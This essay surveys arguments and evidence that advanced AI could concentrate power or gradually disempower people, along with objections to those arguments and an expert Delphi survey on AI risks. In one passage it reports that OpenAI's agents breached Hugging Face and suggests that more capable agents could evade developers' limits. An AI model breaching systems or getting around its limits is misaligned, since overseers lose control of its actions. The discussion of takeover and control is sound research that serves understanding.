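Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she describes a future United States that still holds elections. Political parties use AI systems from large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the most generous state payments. Voters are getting richer and have little reason to complain. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what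 the public believes.

Strikes would be ineffective in this scenario because nobody needs the strikers' labour. Elections would have little effect because voters choose between candidates the companies have already accepted. The information gap protects the arrangement, since people cannot object to decisions they don't know about. Hadshar is particularly concerned about journalists and judges, who may have to rely on AI to sort through far more material than they can read.

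Qureshi asked why people would believe what AI systems told them about the powerful. Hadshar replied that if the systems were bad enough, people might stop using them, which would avoid some of the worst outcomes. She worries more about distortion too mild to make people collectively stop using them. The experiments on biased autocomplete support this concern, because most participants did not notice the slant, though they had no particular reason to look for one. Journalists looked for a slant in Grok and measured it, but their analysis of the gradual shift came almost two months later.

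Hadshar's argument depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. If AI had stopped improving in late 2025, she would have expected only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. She also thinks the danger is greater when powerful people deliberately pursue control than when structural forces act alone, and she expects deliberate attempts. Her scenario is therefore only partly an example of unplanned centralisation.

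### Loss of influence with nobody in charge

Kulveit and colleagues give the more structural argument. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence. AI systems also pursue existing harmful incentives more effectively than people did. Eventually, people may be unable to obtain enough resources even to survive.

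This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that does so falls behind its rivals. Attempts to help can also move the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but its citizens then depend on a state that hardly needs them.

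People would also understand less of what was happening. Citizens and courts can question a human official, but an AI system's decision may be too complicated for a person to review, and reviewers would probably need more AI to help them. Citizens could live under laws they cannot understand without an AI assistant. They would face asymmetric understanding in Brunnermeier's sense, but possibly with no company or ruler that understood more than they did. In that case, control would not be centralised as defined at the start, and breaking up a dominant company would not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

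Some of the argument can be checked against data. Labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. A large and lasting fall would be evidence for the economic part of the scenario. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Neither figure would show that people had lost political power, which is the most important part of the scenario and the hardest to measure.

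### Why such an arrangement might last

Unlike past tyrannies, a single world power would face no threat of conquest by other countries or competition from them. Hadshar notes that other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union collapsed while competing visibly with societies that were organised differently.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model to show how one country or company might get that far ahead. Suppose an economy's size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *t*², so that its growth keeps accelerating, and the leader is one unit of time ahead of a follower on the same path. The leader is then larger by a factor of

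*e*^((*t* + 1)² − *t*²) = *e*^(2*t* + 1),

which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, where size is *e* to the power *t*, the same head start would keep the leader about 2.7 times as large indefinitely. The widening gap therefore depends on growth continuing to accelerate. It also assumes that the follower can't catch up by copying, which open-weight developers have so far done within months.

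Once in power, a regime could use AI to preserve itself. It could keep a copy of a loyal model and replace its workforce with fresh copies whenever it liked, so its officials' loyalty would not fade from one generation to the next. But even a loyal copy could serve the regime badly if its instructions were a decade out of date. Rival powers might also have AI systems enforce a treaty permanently, even if both sides came to regret it. Hadshar also mentions that several concentrated powers could use such a treaty to divide the world without competing, but says this may not be technically feasible.

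Rapid technological change could also prevent correction. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may fit a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions continue at their usual pace. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The break-up of AT&T took seven decades, and a response that slow would span seven centuries' worth of technological change.

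### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that limits it. In their scenario, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies they disliked, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. In the sociologist Robert Merton's example, a false rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise start a political movement long before anyone had lost it.

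This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable. Like the loop between control and information, the process could level off if the forces against it were strong enough. But the objection is less convincing as reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Protest may be very effective while employers and armies still need people, and much less so afterwards, so a lot depends on whether people act early enough. Jedlička does not promise a peaceful outcome either, since he thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

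Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, think that complete centralisation is harder to achieve and easier to fight than it looks. They use Hayek's argument about local knowledge to say that a central planner would need "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person", and that people have long resisted attempts to watch and plan their lives. They propose giving individuals AI tools trained on each person's own knowledge, so that people remain economically useful. They plan to build such tools, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

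They concede in a footnote that a ruler can take over the world without running it well. The history of resistance may also be a poor guide to how people treat AI assistants. People hide things from tax inspectors, but they willingly tell an assistant about their debts, health and plans because they get something useful in return.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentrated power is not enough to show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why every means of correction fails, and evidence for one step doesn't count as evidence for the next. They add that a failure to recover by a certain date would not prove that recovery was impossible.

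They also warn against counting only sudden disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, and a 5% chance that such a catastrophe would cause permanent loss. This route contributes 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, to existential risk. If there is also a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment without any such catastrophe, the total is 1.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from the gradual route, which a risk assessment limited to sudden disasters would miss.

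### Concentrated or widely shared AI

Some people think AI favours large organisations by default. A developer can choose what a model learns, test thousands of prompts on it and reset it after each trial, which no employer can do with staff. Building better models has also required a lot of money. Rich companies and governments could therefore turn money directly into loyal labour.

There are two main replies to this argument. The first is that running a trained model costs far less than training it, so its skills can spread cheaply to people who could never have built it. The second is that developers do not control their systems as well as the argument assumes. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, and more capable agents might find more ways around developers' limits. The second reply weakens the claim that an operator could become all-powerful, but it gives little reason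 to think the future will be safer.

Regulation could either spread control of AI or concentrate it. A pause that applied equally to all the leading developers would let others catch up, while one that bound only half of them would extend the other half's lead. Any political party would want to control a government panel that could approve or reject every new use of AI. Legislators could reduce the danger of partisan control by limiting the panel to specific, measurable safety concerns and giving applicants a right of appeal.

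Spreading powerful AI as widely as possible has its own dangers, because terrorists and dictatorships would get it too. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that 10 billion drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person alive, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Better surveillance might help stop a group from building such weapons and could expose a planned coup, but it would also give an authoritarian government more control. A disaster caused by a small group would strengthen the case for the central monitoring that many opponents of concentrated power want to avoid.

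MacAskill and Moorhouse favour keeping access to leading models open to many parties and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. If companies host the models, many people can use them without being able to remove their safeguards, which preserves some protection against people using them to make weapons. But the companies can still change a model's answers or withdraw it. Releasing the weights removes that power, but also much of the protection. No one has yet proposed an arrangement that eliminates both the risk of weapons and the risk of control by the host companies.

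Hadshar sees the same difficulty in narrower remedies. Auditors could check AI models for secret loyalties, making it harder for a company to stage a coup. But those checks could also prevent a well-meaning company from keeping a hidden way to disable its models if a government tried to seize power with them. Closer government oversight of companies has the opposite weakness. She is more hopeful about AI tools that help large numbers of people coordinate, although plotters could use those too.

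### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

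Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. The researchers invited 826 people, either directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and a fifth of them completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so.

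Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), that it might cause by late 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once on the assumption that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

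| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The differences in average severity are tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation's 18% runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, so its exact rank in the table means little. There is better evidence that it is among the leading concerns. When all 272 experts could name up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If all the experts had picked three at random, 12.5% of them would have named each risk.

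The experts expected safeguards to help less with power centralisation than with some other problems. They estimated that practical efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about two-fifths, compared with more than half for competitive dynamics. One participant argued that the organisations developing AI are often those best placed to gain from it, and that technical fixes alone cannot easily reverse this.

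The 18% covers a broader set of outcomes than lock-in. The survey's category includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power. Its catastrophic level includes global democratic collapse and authoritarian lock-in, more than a million deaths, or financial losses of at least $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert who expected a costly economic upheaval could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected permanent tyranny. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes are not equally bad, and suggest that lock-in may belong in the same severity class as more than 100 million deaths.

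About 80 of the experts reported expertise in power centralisation, and they had probably read many of the same arguments. Reading one another's reasons between rounds may have corrected misunderstandings, but it also made their final answers less independent. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement was greater for risks such as this one, which have no historical record to guide estimates.

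### Other forecasts

Forecasters with good records on other questions tend to give lower probabilities of extreme events than specialists do. Saeri and colleagues compare the results of their Delphi study with two forecasting projects, published in 2023 and 2025, whose estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the gap arises because those projects used a threshold of 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study used one million. In the 2023 project, forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%. None of these figures is specific to centralised control, and a permanent dictatorship that killed few people would not count towards any of them.

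The Delphi estimates also cover only five years, which limits their use in judging the scenarios. In February 2025, the community forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was that the first general AI system would arrive in mid-2030. Metaculus's tests for such a system included a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell it from a human. On that forecast, the Delphi study's period would end only months after AI became capable of much of the work that the scenarios require. Most of the processes described by Hadshar and by Kulveit and colleagues would take longer than that, so the absence of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 would be weak evidence against them.
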